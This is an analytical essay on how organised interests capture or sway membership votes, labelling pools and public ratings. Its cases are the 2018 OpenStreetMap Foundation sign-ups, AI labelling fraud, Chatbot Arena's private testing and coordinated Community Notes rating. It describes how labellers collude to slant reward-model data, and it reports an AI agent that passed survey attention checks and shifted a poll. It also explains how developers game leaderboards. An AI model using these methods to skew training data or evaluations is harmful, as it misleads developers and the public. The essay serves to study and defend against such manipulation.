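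The board learned of the applications on 20 November. The foundation's rules let it reject an application without giving a reason, but only within seven days, so it had about two days left. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Board/Minutes/2018-12-20* (2018) record that the board voted four to three against provisionally rejecting the applications while volunteers investigated. The three directors who favoured provisional rejection said they were not assuming ill intent. The other four answered that the board had no sound legal basis for a delay because nobody had substantiated the suspicion of fabricated accounts.

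In 2011, a similar influx of people connected with the company Skobbler amounted to about 10 per cent of the voting members. Nobody suspected wrongdoing, but the board delayed their admission until the day after the election. The same step in 2018 would have removed the risk without accusing anyone.

The newcomers could not vote because, by the board's count, they had applied a few hours too late. The rules required voters to have been members throughout the 30 days before the meeting on 15 December, and the board counted from the start of 15 November, as it had in earlier years. It acknowledged that this was "not the only legal interpretation" of the rule.

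### What the investigators found

Steve Friedl and Guillaume Rischard, two volunteers from the Membership Working Group, which handles applications, spent more than a month investigating the sign-ups. Spreng and Rischard (2019) later explained to other mappers that the applications had arrived within a very short time and looked unusually alike. All the applicants had chosen the same class of membership and used the same email provider. They had left out their OpenStreetMap usernames and typed their names without capital letters. Their PayPal payments had taken unusually long to complete.

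In a post signed Steve and Guillaume (2019), the investigators concluded that GlobalLogic had directed the campaign and that its employees had not signed up individually. They called the company's explanations contradictory and not credible. GlobalLogic told the board that none of the accounts was fake, and one of its managers wrote on a mailing list that more than 100 staff had registered "voluntarily" after encouragement. Part of the company's account may be true, since real employees could have agreed to join while somebody else filled in the forms. The investigators themselves described the applicants as 100 people employed by one company, which would make the sign-up packing rather than a Sybil attack.

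The motive is unproven, but the investigators wrote that they strongly suspected an attempt to influence the election. The best evidence is that GlobalLogic asked the board whether its employees could vote and then appealed to it about the deadline. The company evidently cared about the votes, but nobody has published an instruction to support a particular candidate. Rischard had a stake in the outcome because he was a candidate in that election. However, the shared internet address and the matching forms do not depend on his judgement, and five of the seven candidates had called for a full investigation.

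On the day of the sign-ups, the board also approved guidelines for companies and other groups that organise editing. These would apply to GlobalLogic, but coincidence is enough to explain the timing. The board regularly met on the third Thursday of the month, which was 15 November, and the date of the annual meeting determined the voting deadline.

Two board members met GlobalLogic's representatives online on 23 January 2019. Three days later the working group released its report to the members, while the board was still asking for time to agree on a statement. GlobalLogic then offered to withdraw the memberships, and the board accepted on 20 February.

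### What 100 votes could have won

In the next election, 539 valid votes filled four seats, and a candidate needed 108 votes to win one (OpenStreetMap Foundation, *Annual General Meetings/2019/Election to Board*, 2019). Another 100 votes would have raised the threshold to 128. A newcomer with all 100 as first choices would still have started in second place, behind Rischard's 164 and well ahead of the next candidate's 55, and would very probably have won a seat.

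Electing a candidate was harder in 2018 because only two seats were available, which set the threshold at just over a third of the votes. At the 2019 turnout, plus the 100 newcomers, a candidate would have needed 214 votes. The bloc could not have elected anyone alone, but it could have decided a close contest. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Annual General Meetings/2024/Minutes* (2024) include a remark that 17 votes had decided the 2017 election.

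Even two of the seven board seats would not have given GlobalLogic control. The mass sign-up was at most a failed attempt to gain influence that might later have grown into capture.

### Longer waits and a mapping requirement

In December 2019 the members approved several changes that the board and the working group had proposed in the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Suggested AoA changes/AGM resolutions*. The document proposed waiting periods, which would force anyone trying to "game" the system to plan further ahead. It called each waiting period "one small building block" and did not claim that this would make manipulation impossible.

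| Rule | November 2018 | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the board to reject an application | 7 days | 30 days |
| Membership required before voting | 30 days | 90 days |
| Membership required before joining the board | None | 180 days |
| Mapping required before joining | None | 21 days, with an account at least three months old |

The first three changes date from 2019. The members also limited directors to three election wins in any eight board elections but rejected a permanent limit, according to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Annual General Meetings/2019* (2019). Another change offered free membership to active contributors, defined by default as people who have mapped on at least 42 days in the past year. This was partly defensive, since 100 newcomers matter less in a larger electorate. By 2024 the foundation had 1,971 eligible voters, so 100 newcomers would have made up about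 5 per cent.

The mapping requirement took longer. In 2020, 79 per cent of voters told the board to draw up proposals for one (OpenStreetMap Foundation, *Annual General Meetings/2020/Suggested resolutions*, 2020). The board introduced a minimum of 16 days of mapping in June 2022, then raised it to 21, the median answer in a survey of members (OpenStreetMap Foundation, *Board/Minutes/2022-11*, 2022). The board can make exceptions for people who contribute in other ways.

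Someone who opens an account today must therefore wait about six months before voting, far longer than the three-week wait that Sweden's standards institute introduced after the vote on Microsoft's format. But the mapping requirement is least effective against a company like GlobalLogic. Its employees edited the map for a living, so they could complete the 21 days of mapping in about a month of ordinary work, and many would already have old enough accounts. One mapper who commented on the investigators' post thought a bot could easily meet such a requirement.

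The rules have been hard to administer. In 2024 the foundation told 122 people that they had joined too recently to vote. Spreng (2024) reported in *Comments from Michael (datendelphin) on the AGM transcript* that some of them had been members for years, and that 18 received a ballot after complaining. Courtney Cook Williamson, one of those wrongly turned away, worried about people who had believed the notice. Spreng replied that the notice clearly stated the reason, so long-standing members should have spotted the mistake.

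The software also made the opposite error from about December 2023, when a bug began letting people claim free membership without passing the mapping check. Arnalie, in *Awareness on Membership software (CiviCRM) issues under Membership WG and Board review*, reported 573 applications since then. In about 200 of them (35 per cent), the username was missing or invalid, or the applicant had not met the criteria. Some of the invalid usernames may have been harmless, because mappers can change theirs. A few overworked volunteers maintained this safeguard, and a contractor who had written part of the software had stopped replying to them.

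The 180-day rule also had the side effect of preventing some people who had belonged to the foundation for years from standing for election. They had been associate members, who can vote for the board but are not legally full members, and the rule did not count that time. In the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Annual General Meetings/2021/Suggested resolutions* (2021), the board proposed counting time as an associate member.

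### Rules for organised editing

Membership rules govern who controls the OpenStreetMap Foundation, while the guidelines of 15 November 2018 deal with the map. The foundation explained that paid editing could cause communication problems between employees and volunteers, "or even an imbalance of power".

Under the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Organised Editing Guidelines* (2018), the organiser of a substantial project should publish a page explaining who is coordinating it, why, how long it will last, what data it will use and, if participants' performance is measured, how. The organiser should tell the affected mappers at least two weeks before starting, except in an emergency, and label every set of edits so that others can trace it. Hiding the work behind many accounts or misleading names is against the guidelines.

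Nobody has to approve a project in advance, and silence counts as consent. Volunteers may undo problematic edits, and the foundation may ban individuals or organisations in severe or repeated cases. However, these are by their own description guidelines and "not a policy", and participants need not list their accounts. The guidelines therefore make honest companies easier to monitor, but a company that concealed its involvement would be caught only if someone noticed a pattern in the edits.

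### What companies may do now

Companies can become corporate members for between €750 and €30,000 a year. Corporate members cannot vote, but their employees can join and vote as individuals. In 2021 the board decided that it did not object to employers paying the membership fee, or to colleagues discussing an election on the company's chat system. It was concerned about a company hiring people and requiring them by contract to vote a certain way. Outsiders would find it hard to discover such a contract, but because the ballot is secret, the employer could not easily check that its staff had complied.

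Board members now face stricter rules about their own employers. In 2018 a director with a conflict of interest had to abstain from voting. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* now also bars the director from the discussion, unless a majority of the other directors agree to let them take part and no more than one objects. One of the policy's examples of a conflict is a decision regulating how a company edits the map. The director must declare that a conflict exists but need not explain it.

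These rules would not prevent a company from gaining influence through donations. In the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Board/Minutes/2022-02-S2S/Takeover protection* (2022), the director Jean-Marc Liotier thought a gradual takeover more likely than a sudden one. The notes describe the foundation as already "lenient towards companies who give the OSMF large sums of money" when enforcing its licence. Participants suggested diversifying its income, though one pointed out that several companies with the same opinion do not add much diversity. A special committee on takeovers had written a preliminary report, but only one board member had received it.

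Lenient enforcement is a more plausible route to gradual capture than another mass sign-up, because no single decision would alarm the members. The notes are candid self-criticism and don't show that donors controlled the board.

### Interests and checks in citizen science

In citizen science, volunteers collect or classify data for research, and some have strong views about what the data should show. *Rise of the citizen scientist*, an August 2015 editorial in the journal *Nature*, raised this problem. It gave the example of opponents of fracking, who might help to monitor pollution because they want evidence of harm. It also mentioned Australian volunteers who counted koalas and whose views on protecting the animals differed from the general public's. The editors wanted projects to be open about volunteers' motives.

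Professional scientists also have employers, funders and convictions, and journals usually ask them to declare these interests, not to give up their research. Some projects exist openly to campaign, which makes them advocacy and not capture. Since the 1990s, for example, "bucket brigades" of Americans living near refineries have collected air samples to press for tighter controls.

Citizen science projects mostly design their data checks to catch honest mistakes. At eBird, where birdwatchers report what they have seen, software flags species and numbers that are unusual for the place and date, and local experts review them. This would probably stop a group from inventing a rare eagle to block a building project, but it would be less likely to catch the group slightly inflating its counts of common birds, or a developer's allies leaving birds out.

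Other projects show the same item to many people. Suppose 25 volunteers, chosen at random, classify each photograph, and the majority answer wins. A group that supplied a tenth of all classifications would hold a majority on only about one photograph in six million. If it supplied 40 per cent, it would hold a majority on about 15 per cent of photographs. It would need fewer members if honest volunteers disagreed or if people could choose which photographs to classify.

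Having many volunteers judge the same image does not remove a bias that most of them share. Galaxy Zoo, which asked the public to sort images of galaxies, received too many reports of spirals turning anticlockwise. The astronomers then showed volunteers mirror images of the same galaxies. A real excess would have become clockwise, but it stayed anticlockwise, so the cause was how people saw the images or answered. A similar test could expose a coordinated group that always gave the same answer, but not one that adjusted its answers to each image.

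Comparison with instruments is a stronger check where it is possible. A project can place volunteers' air sensors beside an official monitor and correct or discard those that disagree, whether the cause is a fault or fraud. But a group with accurate sensors could still mislead by putting them all beside the busiest roads. To detect this, researchers would have to examine the readings and also find out who chose the locations.

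There is no public evidence that an organised interest has captured eBird or Galaxy Zoo. One likely reason is that volunteers in such projects supply data but do not elect the people in charge. Professional researchers usually choose the questions, decide which records to keep and publish the results, so a company or state that wanted lasting control would do better to influence them or their funders. Another likely reason is that few people would gain much from misclassifying galaxies. The motive to falsify pollution or wildlife records is stronger, and a project that checks only whether individual records look plausible could miss a group that carefully coordinates false ones.

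## Paid labelling pools and public votes on AI models

Companies that train AI models check their labellers' work much as citizen science projects do, for example by showing the same item to several people. The labellers, however, are paid and usually have no stake in the answers. Labelling pools have often produced bad data, sometimes through organised fraud, but the fraudsters researchers have identified were after the money.

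### From a labeller's answer to a model's behaviour

A developer, or a labelling company working for it, first recruits people. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that opened in 2005, employers posted small tasks and approved workers chose which to do. Kauffman (2026), who worked there full-time, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that more than 500,000 workers had once signed up. Other companies screen applicants for expertise and assign them to projects.

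The labellers then receive instructions, which may be a few lines or a long manual. In a typical comparison task, they read a question and two AI answers and mark the better one. The buyer can check their work in two main ways. It can mix in test questions whose answers it knows and drop people who get too many wrong. It can also have several people label each item and combine their answers, usually by majority. Some methods give more weight to people who tend to agree with the others.

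Developers often use the resulting preference data to train a reward model, a program that scores answers. If two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 73 per cent when the first answer scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. Developers then train the main model to write answers that score highly.

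A slant in the labels can also affect how the reward model scores answers that nobody has labelled. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent preference for one company's products does not.

### When two labellers out of three coordinate

Suppose three people compare two answers about a drug, one of which leaves out a dangerous side effect. If each picks the better answer 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time. If two of them have agreed to choose the answer that favours the drug's maker, the majority is always wrong. A method that rewards agreement will also rate the honest third labeller as the unreliable one.

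Assigning items at random makes a coordinated majority less likely, as it did with the 25 volunteers classifying photographs, but it protects less when only three or five people label each item.

| Share of the pool that coordinates | Items with a coordinated majority, three labels each | Items with a coordinated majority, five labels each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
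| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Collecting five labels per item costs two-thirds more than collecting three, and protects well against a small coordinated group but makes little difference against a large one. The table also understates the damage because it leaves out honest labellers' mistakes, which can let a single coordinated label tip an item. With three labels and a tenth of the pool coordinating, including those mistakes raises the share of targeted items with the wrong result from 2.8 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

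Test questions catch careless people better than coordinated ones, who can answer honestly on every subject except the one they care about. The buyer needs test questions on sensitive subjects too, and has to replace them often, because workers who compare notes will learn to recognise them. The buyer can also look for pairs of labellers who make the same mistakes unusually often. Such a match is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove collusion, because a confusing item can mislead honest people in the same way.

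### Fraud on Mechanical Turk around 2018

Much of the public evidence about bad data comes from academic surveys, which used Mechanical Turk heavily. In 2018 researchers noticed that many nonsensical answers came from the same few locations, and some blamed bots. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018) reported that almost 25 per cent of respondents in one September study used a foreign internet address or a virtual private server, a rented remote computer that can hide its user's location. In two further surveys totalling 2,010 respondents, people using such servers failed more quality checks than any other group.

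CloudResearch's *After the Bot Scare* traced about sixty suspicious locations to data centres. Ryan (2020), in *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, summarised two later studies, which found that most of the fraud came from people outside the United States who clicked through surveys as fast as they could. The fraud reduced the effects measured in experiments by perhaps 10 to 30 per cent. Researchers could filter out many of these people with free web services.

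Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues then investigated who was giving the answers. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes their studies, which ran from 2018 to 2023. The researchers showed problem respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, and 96 per cent gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. They also invited suspected bots to video interviews, and those they spoke to were people.

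Many of these people were part of a business. Litman found social networks where members swapped advice on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker accounts for sale. In *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, Moss describes click farms, people who rent out their accounts and influencers who sell courses in survey fraud. Both have worked for CloudResearch, which sells protection against such fraud and so benefits when researchers worry about it, but the interviews are still strong evidence.

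This was organised fraud rather than capture, because the participants wanted payment and had no shared view on what the surveys should find. They could still bias a result, since problem respondents said yes more often than no, perhaps because a yes can qualify someone for more surveys. In 2020 a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suggested that some Americans were drinking bleach to ward off COVID-19, but attempts to replicate it found serious problems with the data. An organised interest could also exploit the trade in accounts, since buying an established account is much quicker than building up a good record.

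### Workers who let AI do the job

By 2023 workers had an easier way to save effort, which was to use a language model. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to shorten the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers. To find out how many came from a language model, they trained a detector on older summaries written by people and new ones from ChatGPT.

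The detector labelled 21 of the 46 summaries as machine-written at a 50 per cent confidence threshold, and 15 at a 98 per cent threshold. From this, Veselovsky and colleagues estimate that workers produced 33 to 46 per cent of the summaries with AI. They had also recorded keystrokes, so they could check the detector's results. It labelled all five summaries that were typed without any pasting as human-written. The sample was small, though, and language models are ideally suited to summarising, so the rate for other tasks could be quite different.

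Telling workers not to use AI helps only partly. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that up to 24 per cent still used it after researchers asked them not to, citing *Prevalence and prevention*, a 2025 study by a team including Veselovsky. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a later review, puts reported use at close to a third in crowd work that involves a lot of writing.

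These workers were acting individually to save time, but their shortcut undermines majority voting in much the same way as collusion. If three people paste a question into the same chatbot, the buyer pays for three labels but gets roughly one opinion. If the chatbot's answers also favour its maker's products, that bias enters the data even though nobody planned it.

Commercial labelling has had similar trouble. Scale AI, a labelling company, ran a programme called Bulba Experts to help train Google's models, and was supposed to staff it with specialists. Futurism, citing internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained, reports that contributors flooded the programme with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents used the word for gibberish, incorrect information and text generated by GPT models. The reporting suggests that contributors were chasing pay under weak supervision,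 and it contains no sign of a group trying to influence Google's models. Google may not have trained on the spam, because a labelling company can filter work before delivering it.

The problem persisted in September 2026, when *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do their training work. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that the agencies involved managed more than 10,000 contractors and were auditing them for AI use.

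### How many respondents were AI agents in 2026?

A worker who pastes in a chatbot's answers still has to take part, but an AI agent can complete a whole survey alone, so one person could run many agents and pose as many respondents, as in a Sybil attack. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that kept up a consistent invented identity and passed nearly all the standard attention checks, and showed that it could be instructed to shift a poll's result.

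Westwood demonstrated this on his own surveys, which could not show how common such agents were. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is far easier than staying on a platform that tracks each account's devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and another used to advise it. But the distinction is sound, and it applies to labelling companies that keep long records of their workers.

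Two studies in 2026 tried to measure how often AI agents answer online surveys. One, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. It detected agents in 11 to 16 per cent of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1 per cent or less on the other platforms. The flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from older scripted bots. Differences in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than agents did. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. Westwood told Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outsiders could not verify the results because Prolific had not released the tool.

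Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published the materials for *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave the survey to 211 people in person and kept the five tests that people rarely failed but AI agents often did. One checked typing patterns, and another hid an instruction that only a machine would read. Only 2.4 per cent of the verified humans failed at least one of the five tests. On seven online platforms, the share who did so ranged from 6 per cent at Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

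Mechanical Turk performed worst in both studies, and differences in method could explain much of the gap between their figures. Zhang and colleagues' tests can also catch people who look up or paste in answers, while Gordon's team recruited people with high approval ratings. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk permanently on 30 September 2026, but that did not remove the people who had been cheating on it.

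Zhang and colleagues report that an agent whose designer knew every test in advance was never detected. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of one dollar. They reasonably conclude that this would deter anyone trying to earn money from surveys. It would be less of a deterrent to an organised interest trying to sway an oversight body, because a thousand responses would cost little more than $6,000. Such a group would still need a thousand accepted accounts, so checks at enrolment matter more against it than the poor return does. In the same study, agents whose designers did not know the tests failed every time, which is a good argument for keeping tests secret and changing them.

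### Who writes the instructions

The client that pays for labels can steer a pool without placing anyone in it. It picks the items, writes the instructions, sets the correct answers to the test questions and decides whose work to reject. In their summarising task, Veselovsky and colleagues asked workers for "the most important information" and left them to judge what that was. A drug company could add an instruction to concentrate on the benefits. That would affect every label, whereas a coordinated group making up 40 per cent of the pool would control about a third of the items.

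The quality checks would then enforce the client's view, because a worker who insisted on mentioning side effects would fail the test questions and lose access to the work. Workers are in a poor position to object. The trade union report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based on accounts from data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation standards, time pressure and inadequate training among their complaints.

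A company that hires people to teach its chatbot a house style usually isn't capturing the labelling pool, because it is using the pool for its stated purpose. It becomes a problem when the company presents the labels as what people in general prefer, or when a regulator relies on them as independent evidence of safety. The public then needs to see the instructions, the rules for rejecting work, and the test questions once they are no longer in use. An outside body could also have a sample of items labelled again under its own instructions. If the two sets of labels differ sharply, the wording of the instructions has probably influenced the result. Developers may resist publishing their instructions because these reveal how they are shaping a product, but an auditor could read them in confidence.

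### Chatbot Arena and its private tests

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote instead of using a paid pool. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site opened in 2023, and its rankings now influence the press, investors and developers.

Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies the reward model described above. The formula estimates each AI model's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents, so it can rank two models that have never been compared directly. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means voters should prefer the stronger model about 64 per cent of the time. The method assumes that the battles are a fair sample of how each model performs.

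Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's own practices broke this assumption. They combined several sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models, and found that a few developers had been privately testing many unreleased versions. From January to March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 unreleased versions on the main site, and Google had 10. Developers did not have to publish the results, so they could release the version that scored best and say nothing about the others.

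Repeated attempts help even when the models are identical. The team, many of whose members worked for the AI company Cohere, entered two copies of the same Cohere model without telling the site. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

The large developers also received more of the public's questions and votes, which they can use for training. The team estimates that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, shared 29.7 per cent. A single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3 per cent. The site had also quietly stopped showing 205 models, but listed only 47 as retired.

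Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training models on varying amounts of it. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 test questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Other tasks showed little benefit. This suggests that a developer can improve a model's performance on Arena without improving the model overall.

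### What the operators disputed

Arena replied that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It said larger companies submitted more because they built more. It also said that, counting models that handle images, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. Arena's reply at least partly answers the charge of secrecy, but developers can only use an option they know about. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories.

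Some of the other disagreements are about definitions. The operators put open models' share at 40.9 per cent and accused the critics of claiming 8.8 per cent. The 8.8 per cent figure covers only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the finished model. Adding open-weight models brings the critics' total to 38.6 per cent, close to the operators' figure. The operators are also right that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the training experiment is only indirect evidence about Arena. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results closely track Arena's rankings.

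The most important dispute is about how much private testing raises a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two simulated figures, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. The operators objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the critics had set arbitrarily. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrived. They added that the scores of the two identical models had overlapping margins of error.

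Both sides have a point. By a rough calculation, if a developer enters 27 identical models and each score has a margin of error of about 21 points, as in Cohere's test, the highest score will average about 21 points too high through luck alone. Four times as many votes would halve that error, and fresh votes after release would remove it.

Real differences between versions don't fade in this way. If one of the 27 versions pleases Arena's voters more, it will keep its lead however many votes arrive. The Decoder quotes the operators as calling it "a positive thing" if testing helps developers suit millions of people's preferences. That is true only if the same model also serves people well elsewhere. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with a version of its Maverick model tuned for conversation, but released a different version to the public.

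### The rules in 2026

Arena has since tightened several of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the policy as of 30 April 2026, which can be compared with the five changes Singh and colleagues called for.

| Change the critics wanted | Arena's rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | A public model's test must run to the end and its score is published, but developers can withdraw unreleased models and get their results privately |
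| Limit private versions, for instance to three at a time per developer | No fixed number, only the limits of the system |
| Retire proprietary and open models in equal proportion | No such requirement |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the rankings | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones |
| List every retired model | A public list |

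A model that developers tested anonymously now carries a "preliminary" score until it has collected enough votes after its release, which addresses the part of the advantage that comes from luck. A developer that wants a ranking before general release must also confirm in writing that the ranked and released versions are identical, and Arena will remove the model if they differ. This rule is aimed at what happened with Maverick. Developers can still run unlimited private tests and gain data from them, since Arena still shares the conversations with them.

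Arena's operators have a financial reason to keep large developers content, because AI developers are natural customers for a company that evaluates AI. Arena began as a university project in Berkeley and became a company that raised $100 million in May 2025 from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. Cohere also had an interest, as a smaller competitor whose models stood to gain from the changes its researchers proposed.

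The evidence supports a finding of unequal access to Arena, under rules that the operators chose and could change, but it doesn't show that the large developers captured Arena. Singh and colleagues suggest that some problems grew gradually out of design choices and concessions to big companies, and slow capture might look like that from outside. But these companies were competing for the same top place, and there is no public evidence that they coordinated or dictated the rules. The critics also got some of what they asked for.

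### Protecting a public vote

People who coordinate their votes can also move a model up or down a public ranking. Arena's first defence is to hide the models' names and choose the pairs itself, so voters can't select a favourite and vote for it. If 100 models were equally likely to appear, each would be in 2 per cent of battles, and a group would need about 50 battles for each vote on its target model. For a model that appears in 34 per cent of battles, the group would need only about three. Spreading battles evenly makes the ranking harder to manipulate as well as fairer to small developers.

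Operators can also adapt the test questions that labelling companies use. They could occasionally show a pair in which one answer is plainly wrong, and give less weight to accounts that keep choosing it. This would catch careless or automated voting, but a coordinated group could pass by voting honestly in every comparison that did not involve its target. To detect such a group, operators would do better to identify clusters of accounts that vote unusually alike and recalculate the ranking with each cluster left out in turn. If a model drops ten places when a cluster of 200 accounts is left out, the operators should examine those accounts before publishing the model's score.

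Requiring verified accounts would put off casual visitors, whose variety is the main reason for asking the public. Holding back new accounts' votes for a few days, like the waiting periods at Sweden's standards institute and the OpenStreetMap Foundation, would do less harm. Choosing the voters by lot would give stronger protection but be more expensive. Another option is to look for agreement between people who usually disagree, as X's Community Notes does.

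Outsiders can check some of this because Arena publishes its ranking software and a portion of its votes. The published rankings don't show abandoned private tests, so Singh and colleagues had to collect about 5,800 battles from the website to count them. A public register could list each private test when it begins, then add the developer's name and the result once a related model is released. Developers could still try out unfinished models anonymously, but readers would know whether a score came from one attempt or 27.

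## Coordinated rating in Community Notes

Chatbot Arena counts every vote equally, so a group can raise a model's rank by casting enough votes. Community Notes, X's programme of user-written corrections, instead decides which notes the public sees with a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. This makes it hard for one political camp to get its own notes displayed. But it can also make other people's notes easier to block, because a group that wants a note hidden only has to prevent agreement.

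### How a note reaches the public

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch, according to Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026). An early version used a simple majority threshold, as Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) mention in *Gaming Consensus*, a study by researchers at Stanford University and X.

Contributors propose a note, usually a sentence or two with a link to a source, on a post they consider misleading. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that these contributors now include AI programs run by X itself. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". They need a verified phone number but can rate any note. Until enough of them agree, the note has the status "Needs More Ratings" and the public does not see it. The software recalculates scores as ratings come in, so a displayed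 note can disappear. After two weeks, the note's status locks.

Of the 1.85 million notes in X's data in January 2025, only 7.9 per cent had the status "helpful", which makes a note public. Contributors had rejected 4 per cent, and the other 88 per cent still needed more ratings.

### The scoring formula

X's software treats "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then tries to predict every rating with one formula:

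predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how readily people in general rate notes as helpful, and leniency is how far one person departs from that. The two viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. Their product raises the predicted rating if the rater and note are on the same side, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The software is given no information about anyone's politics and works out the viewpoints from past ratings alone, choosing all the numbers together so that the predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings.

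A note's score is the support that remains after accounting for raters' leniency and the viewpoint they share with the note. X normally displays a note if this score passes about 0.40. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), Truong, Wu and colleagues, who ran X's published code, report that the note's viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

The software makes the rule stricter by penalising large values for a note's score five times as heavily as large values for its viewpoint. When shared viewpoint could explain a note's support, the software therefore attributes most of that support to viewpoint.

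Suppose raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and all have average leniency. The overall mean is 0.17, the figure Truong and colleagues obtained from X's data. Twenty people from one camp rate a note and all find it helpful, so each rating is 0.83 above the mean. The best fit attributes 0.67 of this to the shared viewpoint and only 0.13 to the note, with a little left over. Ten people from each camp rate a second note, and seven of the ten in each camp find it helpful. Viewpoint can't explain support that is equally strong in both camps, so the fit attributes it to the note, which scores 0.46.

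| Who rated the note | Share rating it helpful | Note's score | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people from one camp, all in favour | 100% | 0.13 | No |
| 10 from each camp, one camp all in favour and the other all against | 50% | 0.29 | No |
| 10 from each camp, 7 in favour on each side | 70% | 0.46 | Yes |

By the same arithmetic, a few people can hide a note. If three more people from one camp rate the last note "not helpful", its score falls to 0.39 and it disappears. With 200 ratings instead of 20, hiding it would take about 25 people.

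### Five accounts in the British election

The best-documented attempt to manipulate Community Notes through coordinated rating took place during the 2024 British general election. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, identified five accounts on X that worked together to remove notes from Conservative posts. The five voted down 97 per cent of the corrective notes on 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts tied to the party and its candidates. They also regularly submitted their own notes, sometimes identically worded, to say that no correction was needed. Two of the five were active almost only during the election.

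The shared targets and identical wording are good evidence of coordination, although one person running five accounts would produce the same pattern. Indicator could not tell who was behind the accounts. The Conservative and Labour press offices and X did not answer its questions.

The group's effect is less certain. An unusually large share of the notes on the 84 posts lost their "helpful" status, but the group failed to remove some of them, and some of its objections were right. A prime minister's posts during an election also attract many partisans who would rate against the notes without instructions, so some of the notes would probably have disappeared anyway. Rerunning X's software without the five accounts' ratings would give a better estimate of how many notes they removed. In any case, influencing the notes on one party's posts during one campaign falls well short of capturing Community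 Notes.

Other people have campaigned against notes openly. In March 2025 the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of its X posts. The post claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as code for methamphetamine. The note lost its "helpful" status after about a day. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other.

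An influencer's appeal to followers can work faster than that. *The trust-consensus paradox*, by De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes how an influencer with more than 100,000 followers called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured weather event" and asked them to vote down the note on the post. Negative ratings surged within an hour, and the note disappeared. Another influencer, Jackson Hinkle, made 24 such appeals in 2024, and half of those posts no longer have a visible note. The researchers also looked for foreign influence operations in the data but found no strong evidence that any had manipulated notes effectively.

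### Why displayed notes disappear

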